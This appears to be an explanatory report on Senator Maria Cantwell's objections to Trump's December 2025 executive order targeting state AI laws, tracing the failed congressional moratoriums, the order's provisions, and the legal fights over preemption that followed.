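# Maria Cantwell's opposition to Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws

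## The executive order and the votes in Congress that came before it

Maria Cantwell of Washington State is the ranking member, or senior Democrat, on the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science and Transportation, which handles AI legislation. She chaired the committee until Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to sue states over AI laws his administration considers onerous and to withhold some federal money from those states. Cantwell objected the next day and called for a bipartisan national law instead. The dispute is over who should write the rules for AI while Congress has passed no general AI law, and how far the federal government may go against states that write their own.

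Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes valid federal law prevail over conflicting state law. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Congress does not vote on it, and the president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to issue it.

The money comes mostly from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal fund for broadband in the states. States expected to have more than $21 billion left over after paying for networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025). They had planned to spend these "non-deployment funds" on helping people get online, among other things. The administration withdrew its approval for such spending in June 2025,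 so the money was already in doubt before an executive order tied it to AI.

### The ten-year moratorium

Republicans first tried to stop state AI laws through Congress. In May 2025 Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put a moratorium into that year's budget bill. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) traced the idea to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. In 2024 Thierer had proposed a "learning period" modeled on a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes. His version would have limited burdensome new federal mandates as well as state ones, while Guthrie's applied only to the states.

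Inside Global Tech reported that the committee approved it by 29 votes to 24 on 14 May, over united Democratic opposition. Its defenders presented it as a stopgap. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said, "No one wants this to go on for ten years," and argued that Congress should write a national framework.

The ban covered enforcement but left states free to pass laws. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, from Cantwell's office, argues that this freedom meant little because legislatures were unlikely to pass laws they could not enforce. It lists the laws at risk, including Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, bans on rent-setting software, the right to opt out of automated profiling in 17 states, and states' rules for their own AI purchases. The House exempted laws with criminal penalties before it passed the bill. Some members had not noticed the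 ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she would have voted no had she known about it.

Senate Republicans were trying to pass the moratorium through budget reconciliation, which allows a bill to pass by simple majority where most bills need 60 votes. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions out of such a bill if they are mainly about something other than the budget, and a flat ban on enforcing state laws is hard to justify as budget policy. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. Under his text of 5 June, states would have to observe the "temporary pause" to stay eligible for additional BEAD money, according to Inside Privacy. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this.

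Cantwell opposed both the ban and the condition. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* includes her office's own chronology. On 6 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued new BEAD guidance, she called the guidance and the moratorium a "one-two punch". On 11 June she led Democrats on the Commerce Committee in a letter asking for a markup, the session at which a committee debates and amends a bill.

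On 18 June, Cantwell held a press briefing with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee. She said that 24 states had adopted AI legislation in 2024 "to fill the gap while we are waiting for federal action", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Democrat Cantwell, Republican Blackburn voice opposition to 10-year moratorium*. Nick Brown, Washington's attorney general, said he expected to lose state laws on deepfakes of political candidates and fabricated sexual images. Cruz had argued the other side on Bloomberg the week before, saying that states like California would take a "heavy-handed, nanny state approach" and cripple American leadership in AI.

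A week later, on 25 June, Cruz released revised text, with documents claiming that the moratorium applied only to a new appropriation of $500 million. Cantwell replied, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old*, that the text put conditions on the full $42 billion in broadband funding. A state could turn down a share of $500 million and keep its AI laws, but few could afford to lose their whole broadband allocation. Her office later said that Lutnick, who had to approve each state's broadband plan, could refuse unless the state accepted both the new money and the moratorium. This was a prediction about how he would use his discretion, and it was never tested.

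### The deal that lasted a day

On Sunday 29 June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on a person's name, image and likeness (Axios, 2025). The second exemption mattered to Blackburn because of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that protects performers from AI copies of their voices.

The exemption covered "generally applicable" laws that address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", but a law written to deal with AI burdens AI by design. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, Cantwell gave the example of robocalls. Some states have for decades treated automatic dialers more strictly than human telemarketers, so those laws are not "generally applicable" and would be blocked. She called the deal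 "Section 230 on steroids", after the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

Others read the clause in much the same way as the press release, which is not a neutral guide to the bill. The Institute for Law and AI thought that the placement of a comma made the burden test apply to every law on the exempted list, and concluded that the ELVIS Act itself would probably fail the test. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* includes the institute's comments and those of about two dozen other critics.

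That amendment, which Cantwell filed on 30 June with Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have removed the moratorium entirely. By that night Blackburn had abandoned the compromise and joined Cantwell in offering an amendment under Blackburn's name that would do the same. The U.S. Senate's floor log, *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025), records a 99–1 vote for Blackburn's amendment at 4:24 a.m. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it.

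### How to read 99 to 1

Opponents of preemption have cited this vote ever since, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the count was close a few days earlier. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported on 27 June that opponents had the support of most of the 47 Democrats and needed only a handful of the 53 Republicans. Axios (2025) reported that they needed four.

Then the deal collapsed, and Cruz gave up on the provision. He suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a roll call (Axios, 2025). At that point, a Republican who liked the moratorium had nothing to gain by voting to keep it, and Cruz voted to strike it. He also claimed that the five-year version could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with the deal (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints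 from states*). Cruz had an interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the moratorium, also said that it had looked as if it might survive just hours before.

The senators who led the fight against the moratorium did not reject preemption as such. Blackburn said the states had to stay free to act "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. A year later she was leading talks with the White House on a package to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cantwell said on the night of the vote that it would let senators "work together nationally to provide a new federal framework". Her remarks, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, leave open whether that framework would replace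 state laws or add to them.

Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had publicly opposed the provision, and some Republican senators disliked putting broadband grants at risk. So it seems that the ten-year version, which used broadband money as leverage and offered no federal rules to replace state ones, could not hold a majority. The five-year version never got a vote, but Guthrie said, "We're still gonna work it."

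### The defense bill and the leaked draft

The next attempt came in November, through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill that Congress treats as must-pass. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana said Republican leaders were circulating language to ban the enforcement of state AI laws, StateScoop reported. *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reports that they did so at Trump's request.

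The moratorium was harder for Republicans to pass in the defense bill than in the budget bill, because they could pass a reconciliation bill without Democratic votes, whereas both parties and both chambers negotiate the final defense bill. A person familiar with those talks told Semafor that the moratorium was a "red line" for Democrats. Markey wrote to his Democratic colleagues on 20 November urging them to unite against it. Cantwell led the Democrats in both fights, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026), which describes her as the lead Democratic negotiator on AI and names Scalise as her counterpart in the House.

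On 2 December Scalise conceded to reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Several Republican lawmakers and governors had joined Democrats in opposing the idea. The House passed the bill without preemption on 10 December, and Trump signed his order the next day.

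Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) described the order as a pivot after that failure, but the news site Transformer had posted a leaked draft on 19 November, two weeks before Scalise gave up. The White House was evidently preparing the order while its allies were still pressing Congress. The draft already included the BEAD penalty, in a narrower form than Cruz's. It applied only to the non-deployment funds, while Cruz's version, as Cantwell and Broadband Breakfast read it, put all of the program's money at risk.

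### What the order directs

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the official text of Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register. It gives the following instructions, with most deadlines counted from the date of signing.

| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws | 30 days (10 January 2026) |
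| Commerce Department | Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws, and laws to refer to the Task Force | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| Commerce Department, through its telecommunications agency | Issue a notice that makes states with onerous laws ineligible for BEAD non-deployment funds, as far as federal law allows | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
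| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
| All agencies with discretionary grants | Assess whether they can make grants conditional on a state's AI laws | None |
| White House advisers on AI and on science | Draft a legislative recommendation for a national framework that preempts conflicting state laws | None |

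Much of this depends on the Commerce Department's list, which supplies targets for the Task Force, determines which states lose BEAD money and sets when the FCC must act. The order does not clearly define "onerous". A law qualifies if it conflicts with the policy of sustaining American AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework, which does not exist yet. Commerce must at least include laws that make models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. It has wide latitude over which other laws to include. The order singles out only Colorado's law, on the ground that it "may even force AI models to produce false results".

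The Task Force does not have to wait for the list. The attorney general may sue, arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

The grant provision reaches further than the one on BEAD because it covers discretionary grants across the government. A state that already has an offending law could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs. Cruz offered states a similar bargain in June, but the order requires agencies to determine first whether they may impose such a condition.

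None of these instructions strikes down a state law by itself. Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* noted that the order neither bans state regulation of AI nor creates a national framework.

### Where the exceptions apply

Section 8(b) of the order protects state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), on a state's own procurement and use of AI, and on "other topics as shall be determined". These exceptions do not limit the whole order, although The Spokesman-Review's *Trump moves to stop states from passing AI laws* described them as "carve-outs to allow states to pass laws" on those subjects.

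The text is narrower, because section 8(b) restricts only what the White House advisers may propose to Congress. The sections on the Task Force, the Commerce list, BEAD, other grants, the FCC and the FTC neither repeat nor refer to the exceptions. The opening section does call for protecting children, but only as part of the future national framework. Under the order, the Justice Department could therefore sue over a state's child-safety law for chatbots, and Commerce could put that law on its list and cut off the state's non-deployment funds. A state could not enforce the exceptions in court, because section 9(c) denies any party an enforceable right under the order.

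## Cantwell's objections and the case for the order

In a two-sentence response to the order, which the Senate Commerce Committee published on 12 December 2025, Cantwell objected to its "overly broad preemption". She said the order punishes states, through "lawsuits and funding cuts", for trying to protect people from AI-made fraud, scams and deepfakes, and leaves consumers "without any protection". She called for a "bipartisan national AI framework" that would lead on innovation as well as protect consumers. She is right about the lawsuits and funding cuts, since the order tells agencies to prepare both, but her other claims need closer examination.

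### Too broad, or beyond a president's power

Someone who objects only to the breadth of preemption could still accept a law of Congress that displaced some state rules and left others alone. Cantwell made no argument about presidential power. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, did, saying that an executive order "cannot create law and cannot preempt state authority", according to his office. Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* calls preemption "Congress' job" just before quoting Cantwell, but those are the reporters' words, not hers.

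She does not appear to have made the argument anywhere else. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Want to Keep Non-Deployment Funds* lists her among the senators of both parties who wrote to the federal telecommunications agency on 16 December about the leftover BEAD money. They asked for an accounting of each state's funds (Office of Senator Luján, 2025). In January 2026, Cantwell spoke about competition with China at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Securing the Edge* (2026), does not mention the order or preemption.

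Cantwell told a reporter at that event, "I think getting a federal standard is an important thing to do," but said it had to strike the "right balance" with states' consumer laws, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bipartisan pair of senators acknowledge need for federal AI standard* (2026). She was addressing how much state law should survive a federal standard. The question of whether the FCC or the president could legally preempt state AI laws came from Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat on the same committee, at a hearing, FedScoop reported.

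Cantwell did not say what makes the order too broad. When she used the phrase in June, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she was referring to the moratorium's definition of an "automated decision system", which she thought could stop states from overseeing insurance algorithms, self-driving vehicles and utility rate models. The order has no such definition, but it leaves "onerous" undefined and brings in discretionary grants across the government. Either would support her complaint that it is too broad. "Preemption" fits less well, because the order by itself displaces no state law.

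### Which consumer laws the order could reach

The consumer argument also dates from June 2025, when Cantwell's office published its summary of the state laws the moratorium would block. In the paper on BEAD funding, she wrote that states taking the money would have to leave their consumers "unprotected from AI harms", close to her wording in December. But the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all of these laws at once, while the order works law by law, and some of her examples are more exposed to it than others.

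California's law on training data is probably the most exposed to the order, because the Commerce Department's list and the FCC's proceeding both target disclosure rules. As Cantwell described it in the summary, the law requires developers of generative AI to publish information about the data they used.

Utah requires certain businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. Commerce could list that law on the same ground, but the requirement is small and would be hard to call onerous.

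Washington's deepfake laws fit the order's categories less well. In 2023 the state gave political candidates the right to sue over AI-altered ads that carry no disclosure, and it also lets people sue over fabricated sexual images of themselves. Both laws apply to whoever makes or spreads the material. A deepfake is false by design, so a law against it does not force a model to alter "truthful outputs". The administration could challenge the disclosure rule for ads as compelled speech, but the law on sexual images fits neither category of law that Commerce must list. Commerce could still call that law onerous, because the order leaves it the discretion to do so.

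In one respect the order could reach further than the moratorium, because it has no exception for laws with criminal penalties.

Cantwell's closest example of "scams" is robocalls, which she cited against the Blackburn-Cruz deal. The Senate Commerce Committee noted that Arkansas has restricted automatic dialing since 1981 and Louisiana since 1991. The moratorium defined AI broadly enough to cover simple dialing machines. The order refers only to "State AI laws", and it is hard to imagine the Justice Department suing Arkansas over a 1981 telemarketing rule.

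Cantwell's statement cites frauds, scams and deepfakes. The laws that address these are the easiest to defend, but most of them are not the laws at greatest risk. Her statement does not mention Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, the only law the order singles out.

### "Without any protection"

This overstates the situation in December 2025. A state AI law stays in force until a court blocks it or a legislature repeals it, though a state could also agree to stop enforcing it in return for a grant. None of these things had happened when Cantwell spoke.

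Michael Richards of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce defended the moratorium by pointing out that other laws would still apply if a state lost its AI law. The Federal Trade Commission could still pursue deceptive practices, and state attorneys general could still enforce general laws on consumer protection, privacy and discrimination. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, is a federal law against sexual deepfakes. But general laws leave gaps. A ban on deception helps the victim of an AI scam, but it does not obviously require a company to publish its training data.

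The order's deterrent effect is a better argument for Cantwell's side. The order's main power is the threat of action, according to *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, an article from the Center for American Progress. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, expects states to sue if the administration challenges their laws or withholds their money. But such cases take months or years, and the cost of a court fight can discourage legislators from passing a law even if the federal case is weak.

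The threat to broadband money has worked partly through delay. Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee on 22 April 2026 that he hoped to finish the guidance on non-deployment funds within two months, but members of Congress were still asking for it in a June letter (Office of Representative McClain Delaney, 2026). A legislature considering an AI bill that spring could not know what funding its state might lose. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes how the administration also put direct political pressure on fellow Republicans in Florida and Utah.

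Even so, many states continued to regulate AI. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's law on advanced AI, promised to see the administration "in court". States were considering more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. Cantwell's state passed a law requiring companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

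This does not show that the threat failed. Washington's chatbot law is partly a child-safety measure, and *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said at the signing that the administration would not push back on such measures. The order does not hold the administration to that promise, but legislators may have relied on it. A better test would be whether states dropped bills that put duties on AI developers, though bills that nobody introduces are hard to count.

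### The case for one set of rules

Supporters of the order argue first that fifty sets of rules would burden companies. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), state legislatures had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills, and the cost of complying with varying laws raises barriers to entry. Trump said at the signing that if companies needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states, you can forget it", The Spokesman-Review reported. That was an exaggeration, since none of the laws in Cantwell's summary requires a developer to get a state's approval before releasing a model. But the duties vary, and a company that sells nationally has to keep track of all of them.

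The burden is likely to be worst for start-ups. The Fortune opinion piece *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) points out that the biggest technology companies have compliance departments that "dwarf entire startups". Legal advice on a new state law costs a company of ten people about as much as it costs a company of ten thousand. Laws meant to restrain the largest companies could therefore protect them from competitors.

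Trump also said that without one federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Cruz, who stood beside Trump at the signing, said that "whoever wins, the values of that country will affect all of AI", SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Cruz also praised the light regulation of the internet under President Bill Clinton. He said that the American economy was about the size of Europe's in 1993 and is now more than 50 percent larger, according to Wichita Liberty's *Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control*, an AI-assisted summary of the transcript.

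Cruz attributed that gap to shale drilling as well as technology, so internet policy cannot explain all of it. He was also comparing light regulation with heavy regulation, which is a separate issue from the complaint that companies face a patchwork of rules instead of a single set. The Fortune piece concedes that China's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation" and credits China only with having the same rules everywhere. A strict federal law would also give American companies uniform rules, but it would not satisfy the order, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" one.

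The argument about California is harder to answer. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Spokane, in Cantwell's state, told reporters three days before the signing that California's market is very large, especially if Washington and Oregon follow its lead. He said that by doing nothing, Congress would be "de facto granting the regulation of AI to California". In September 2025 he had introduced a bill that would bar new state AI mandates for five years but keep "basic consumer protection laws", according to his office's *Baumgartner Introduces Bill to Codify Trump Executive Order* (2025).

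This argument does not depend on any estimate of costs. People in Idaho cannot vote out California's legislators, and the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) objects that rule by a few large states "undermines democratic accountability". But the argument is in tension with the complaint about fifty sets of rules, because companies have a single set to the extent that they all follow California's.

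Most of this is a case for a national law, which Cantwell also wants. She doesn't say in her statement whether that law would replace state laws, and supporters of preemption insist that it must. Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of state laws "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, a reply from the libertarian Cato Institute to a later Cantwell proposal.

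The case for the order itself depends on what should happen until Congress acts. The order says that until a national standard exists, the administration must restrain the "most onerous and excessive" state laws. Cantwell has argued since June 2025 that states are right to fill the gap. A national standard could take a long time to pass. In 2024 she and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then a Republican congresswoman from Spokane, proposed a national privacy law that seemed to have a real chance, but the House Republican leadership blocked it.

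### What a patchwork costs

The figure of 1,000 bills is a poor measure of cost. In *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000 AI state bills*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, found that roughly 40 percent were not really about AI, and that roughly 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers. About 80 percent of state bills never become law. At those rates, about 60 of the 1,000 bills would bind developers, and perhaps a dozen of those would become law. Dean Ball, who worked in Trump's science office, thought that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

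A count of laws that states had passed produced a similar result. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) examined 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them (12 percent), from just 12 states, had rules specifically for AI developers or deployers. The others ranged from budgets that fund AI research to bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

These counts are hard to reconcile with Sacks's description of "50 states running in 50 different directions". Still, complying with conflicting demands from a dozen states could be expensive.

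The estimates that business groups cite have a different problem. They don't isolate the cost of a patchwork, which is how much more companies pay because the states' rules differ. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a research group, that Colorado will lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output because of its act. That projection covers only one state's law and was made before the law took effect. The App Association (2025), a trade group, cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up 17 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. That study doesn't measure the effects of American state laws. Both estimate the cost of regulation, and a single federal law with the same requirements would impose much of that cost too.

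*How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, published by AEI, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, suggests that state AI laws could cost billions of dollars but calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". Investment had not visibly suffered by the time of the order. The Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed virtually all American economic growth in the first half of 2025 to the AI boom, and states enacted around 100 AI laws that year. Many of the stricter laws had yet to take effect, so they could still do damage. The App Association itself told S&P Global that "the full economic impact remains uncertain", though it saw a high risk of disruption for small businesses.

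## Whether a president can override state AI laws by order

Cantwell objected to how much state law the order would displace, while other Democrats argued that a president cannot displace any of it. The Supremacy Clause in Article VI gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. An executive order is none of these, so it cannot by itself cancel a state law.

Ted Lieu made this argument most fully in *REP LIEU Statement on Trump's Executive Order Restricting State Regulation of AI* (2025). He called the order an "end run" around the failed attempts in Congress and wrote that "only Congress can establish a national framework that preempts state laws". Like Cantwell, he wanted such a framework. Amy Klobuchar and Ed Markey, both on the Commerce Committee, called the order illegal or likely illegal.

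An executive order can override state law if a statute gives the president power over the subject, so "only Congress" is slightly too strong. In *Letter Carriers v. Austin* (1974), the Supreme Court held that President Nixon's order on labor relations in the federal workforce could limit state libel law because Congress had authorized the order. George W. Bush lacked that kind of authority when he told state courts in 2005 to give effect to an International Court of Justice judgment about Mexican prisoners. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Congress has passed no statute that gives the president power over state AI laws, so Lieu's conclusion holds.

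### What the order claims to do

The administration's defenders can accept all of this, because the order does not claim to void any state law. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, concludes that the order does not and could not void state laws. Some of the confusion comes from headlines such as *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025), although the article itself describes a series of instructions to federal agencies.

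A president may give such instructions. The Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law. If it wins, the Constitution or a federal statute has displaced that law, and the order has only prompted the suit. Congress has also given agencies the power to make rules, and a valid federal rule can preempt state law. The order tells the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money only as far as federal law allows. On this view, Trump has told his officials to use powers they may already have, and the courts will stop them if they don't.

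That is a good answer to the charge that the order is unconstitutional on its face. But it means the order can achieve only what existing law permits, and Congress has passed very little law on AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected the administration to face "an uphill battle, at least on some fronts", and called the order a "pressure-and-positioning instrument" (DWT, 2025).

### Suing the states

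The Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026. The order suggests that the task force rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a court doctrine that bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or unduly burdening it, even where Congress has not acted. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had made a similar argument in September 2025. According to Bullock, the firm argued that proposals such as New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models, would burden the national market and were unlikely to make anyone much safer.

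The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, although nearly all the pork eaten there comes from other states. The producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms across the country, which is close to Michael Baumgartner's complaint about California and AI. The majority ruled against them, holding that a state law generally survives unless it discriminates against out-of-state businesses to favor local ones. State AI laws mostly treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike.

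Supporters of preemption therefore prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law that does not discriminate can still fail if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock thinks state AI laws would pass this test too. The rule that failed in *Pike* required Arizona cantaloupes to be packed in Arizona, to help the state's growers, and the court distinguished it from safety laws. To strike down the RAISE Act, a judge would have to decide that New York's legislators were wrong about its safety benefits.

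This may be a little too confident, because *Ross* left the *Pike* test in place, and four justices would have let the pork producers continue with their claim under it. DWT treats the outcome as depending on engineering. A developer can usually tell which state a user is in, and if it can follow Colorado's rules only for users there, the burden on other states is small. If it has to change the model itself, everyone gets the Colorado version, and a court would have to weigh that burden against the benefits to Colorado. The answer is likely to differ for a rule about labeling chatbots and a rule about how a company trains a model.

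The Task Force can also argue that existing federal regulations preempt a state law. A court would ask whether a company could obey both sets of rules, and whether the state's rule obstructs the purpose of the federal one. Few federal rules cover AI, so state laws have little to conflict with. Bullock adds that companies could bring strong preemption claims themselves. As of December 2025, Bullock knew of none that had done so against the best-known state AI laws.

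The First Amendment may be a better ground for challenging state AI laws, at least those that force companies to disclose information. Courts tolerate compelled disclosure more readily when the information is "factual and uncontroversial", so a state would defend its law as ordinary consumer protection. A claim based on a model's outputs is harder to make because, as DWT points out, it is unsettled whether outputs count as protected speech and, if they do, whether the speaker is the user, the developer or the model.

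### Colorado rewrites its law

Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, which the order names, was an obvious target. It required developers and users of certain AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination, and to document their efforts at length. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it in 2024 but later criticized it. According to Bullock, he supported broad federal preemption to get rid of it. The legislature had already postponed the act's start date to 30 June 2026.

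On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block Colorado's act, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Enforcement was then paused, and the legislature replaced the act before any court had given a final ruling on it. On 13 July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described a new federal proposal aimed at the act, which Colorado had already repealed.

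So the administration saw the law it disliked most disappear without having to prove it unlawful. Colorado would otherwise have had to defend a law its own governor did not want against both a wealthy company and the federal government. A state in that position has good reason to change its law even if it expects to win in court.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to the order. xAI started the case, not the Task Force. Colorado's politicians had been unhappy with the act well before December 2025 and might have rewritten it anyway. According to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026), legislators in other states were also retreating from broad laws on AI bias, after governors had vetoed or derailed them as too hard on the industry. They then proposed narrower bills on subjects such as chatbots for children and employers' use of AI. Colorado is therefore evidence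 that a lawsuit can help end a law with weak support in its own state, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a state's leaders want to keep the law.

The outcome also left the legal question open, because courts normally dismiss a challenge to a law that no longer exists. Other states with rules on algorithmic discrimination still do not know whether theirs would survive a challenge.

The department backed xAI again in Minnesota, which had banned "nudify" tools that use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* on 20 August that a federal judge was considering whether to block the ban. A ban on tools may raise different legal issues from a law against making or sharing the images. Even so, the administration's opposition to the ban makes Cantwell's warning about deepfakes look stronger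 than it did in December 2025.

The Justice Department created another AI task force in November 2026 with a different stated purpose, which is to coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### A disclosure rule from the FCC

An agency can preempt state law only if Congress has given it authority over the subject, expressly or by implication. The FCC would have to find that authority in the Communications Act. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said in 2025 that the agency was "taking a look" at whether the act covers AI.

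Most lawyers who have studied the question think the act does not give the FCC the power to override state AI laws. The act lets the FCC regulate telecommunications services, such as telephone lines, and an AI model is not one. DWT would class AI as an "information service", which the firm says the FCC has no authority to regulate. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, argued that AI is not an information service either, which would also leave the FCC without the power to override state laws.

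The FCC would also get little help from the courts. Until 2024, judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice. Under its "major questions" doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance must also show that Congress clearly granted it. Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, called the attempt to use the Communications Act against state AI laws "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

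Bullock suggested a more modest reading of this part of the order, in which the FCC would only draft a standard for Congress to enact. That would be lawful, but Congress would still have to pass the standard, and preemption has failed to get enough votes there.

The FCC does not have to act until Commerce publishes its list of onerous state laws. The list was due in March 2026 but does not appear to have come out.

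### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC went further on 1 July 2026, when it released a proposed policy statement almost four months late. The agency warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

The legal basis is the FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices. Under the agency's precedents, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. The administration argues that a model trained to avoid unequal results for different groups may give false answers, misleading consumers who expect accurate ones.

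Colorado's original act was a poor example of this, because it prohibited only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, and Bullock found nothing in it that required an untruthful output. A company can also avoid deceiving anyone by explaining what it has done. The proposal seems to allow this, since it targets undisclosed changes, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026). That considerably weakens the case for preemption. If a developer can follow a state's law and satisfy the FTC by adding a notice, the two do not conflict, and the state's law can stand.

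A policy statement generally cannot preempt state law. Bullock found no instance in which the FTC had used its power over deception to displace a state's civil rights or consumer law. The statement could still matter to companies because, as DWT notes, FTC policies can lead to investigations and penalties. A developer might then ask a state to relax its law, or use the FTC's reasoning to challenge the law in court.

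Opponents objected that the FTC would judge which answers are true. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) described how Congress curbed the agency's powers after it tried in 1978 to restrict television advertising of sugary foods to children. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

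### Withholding the money

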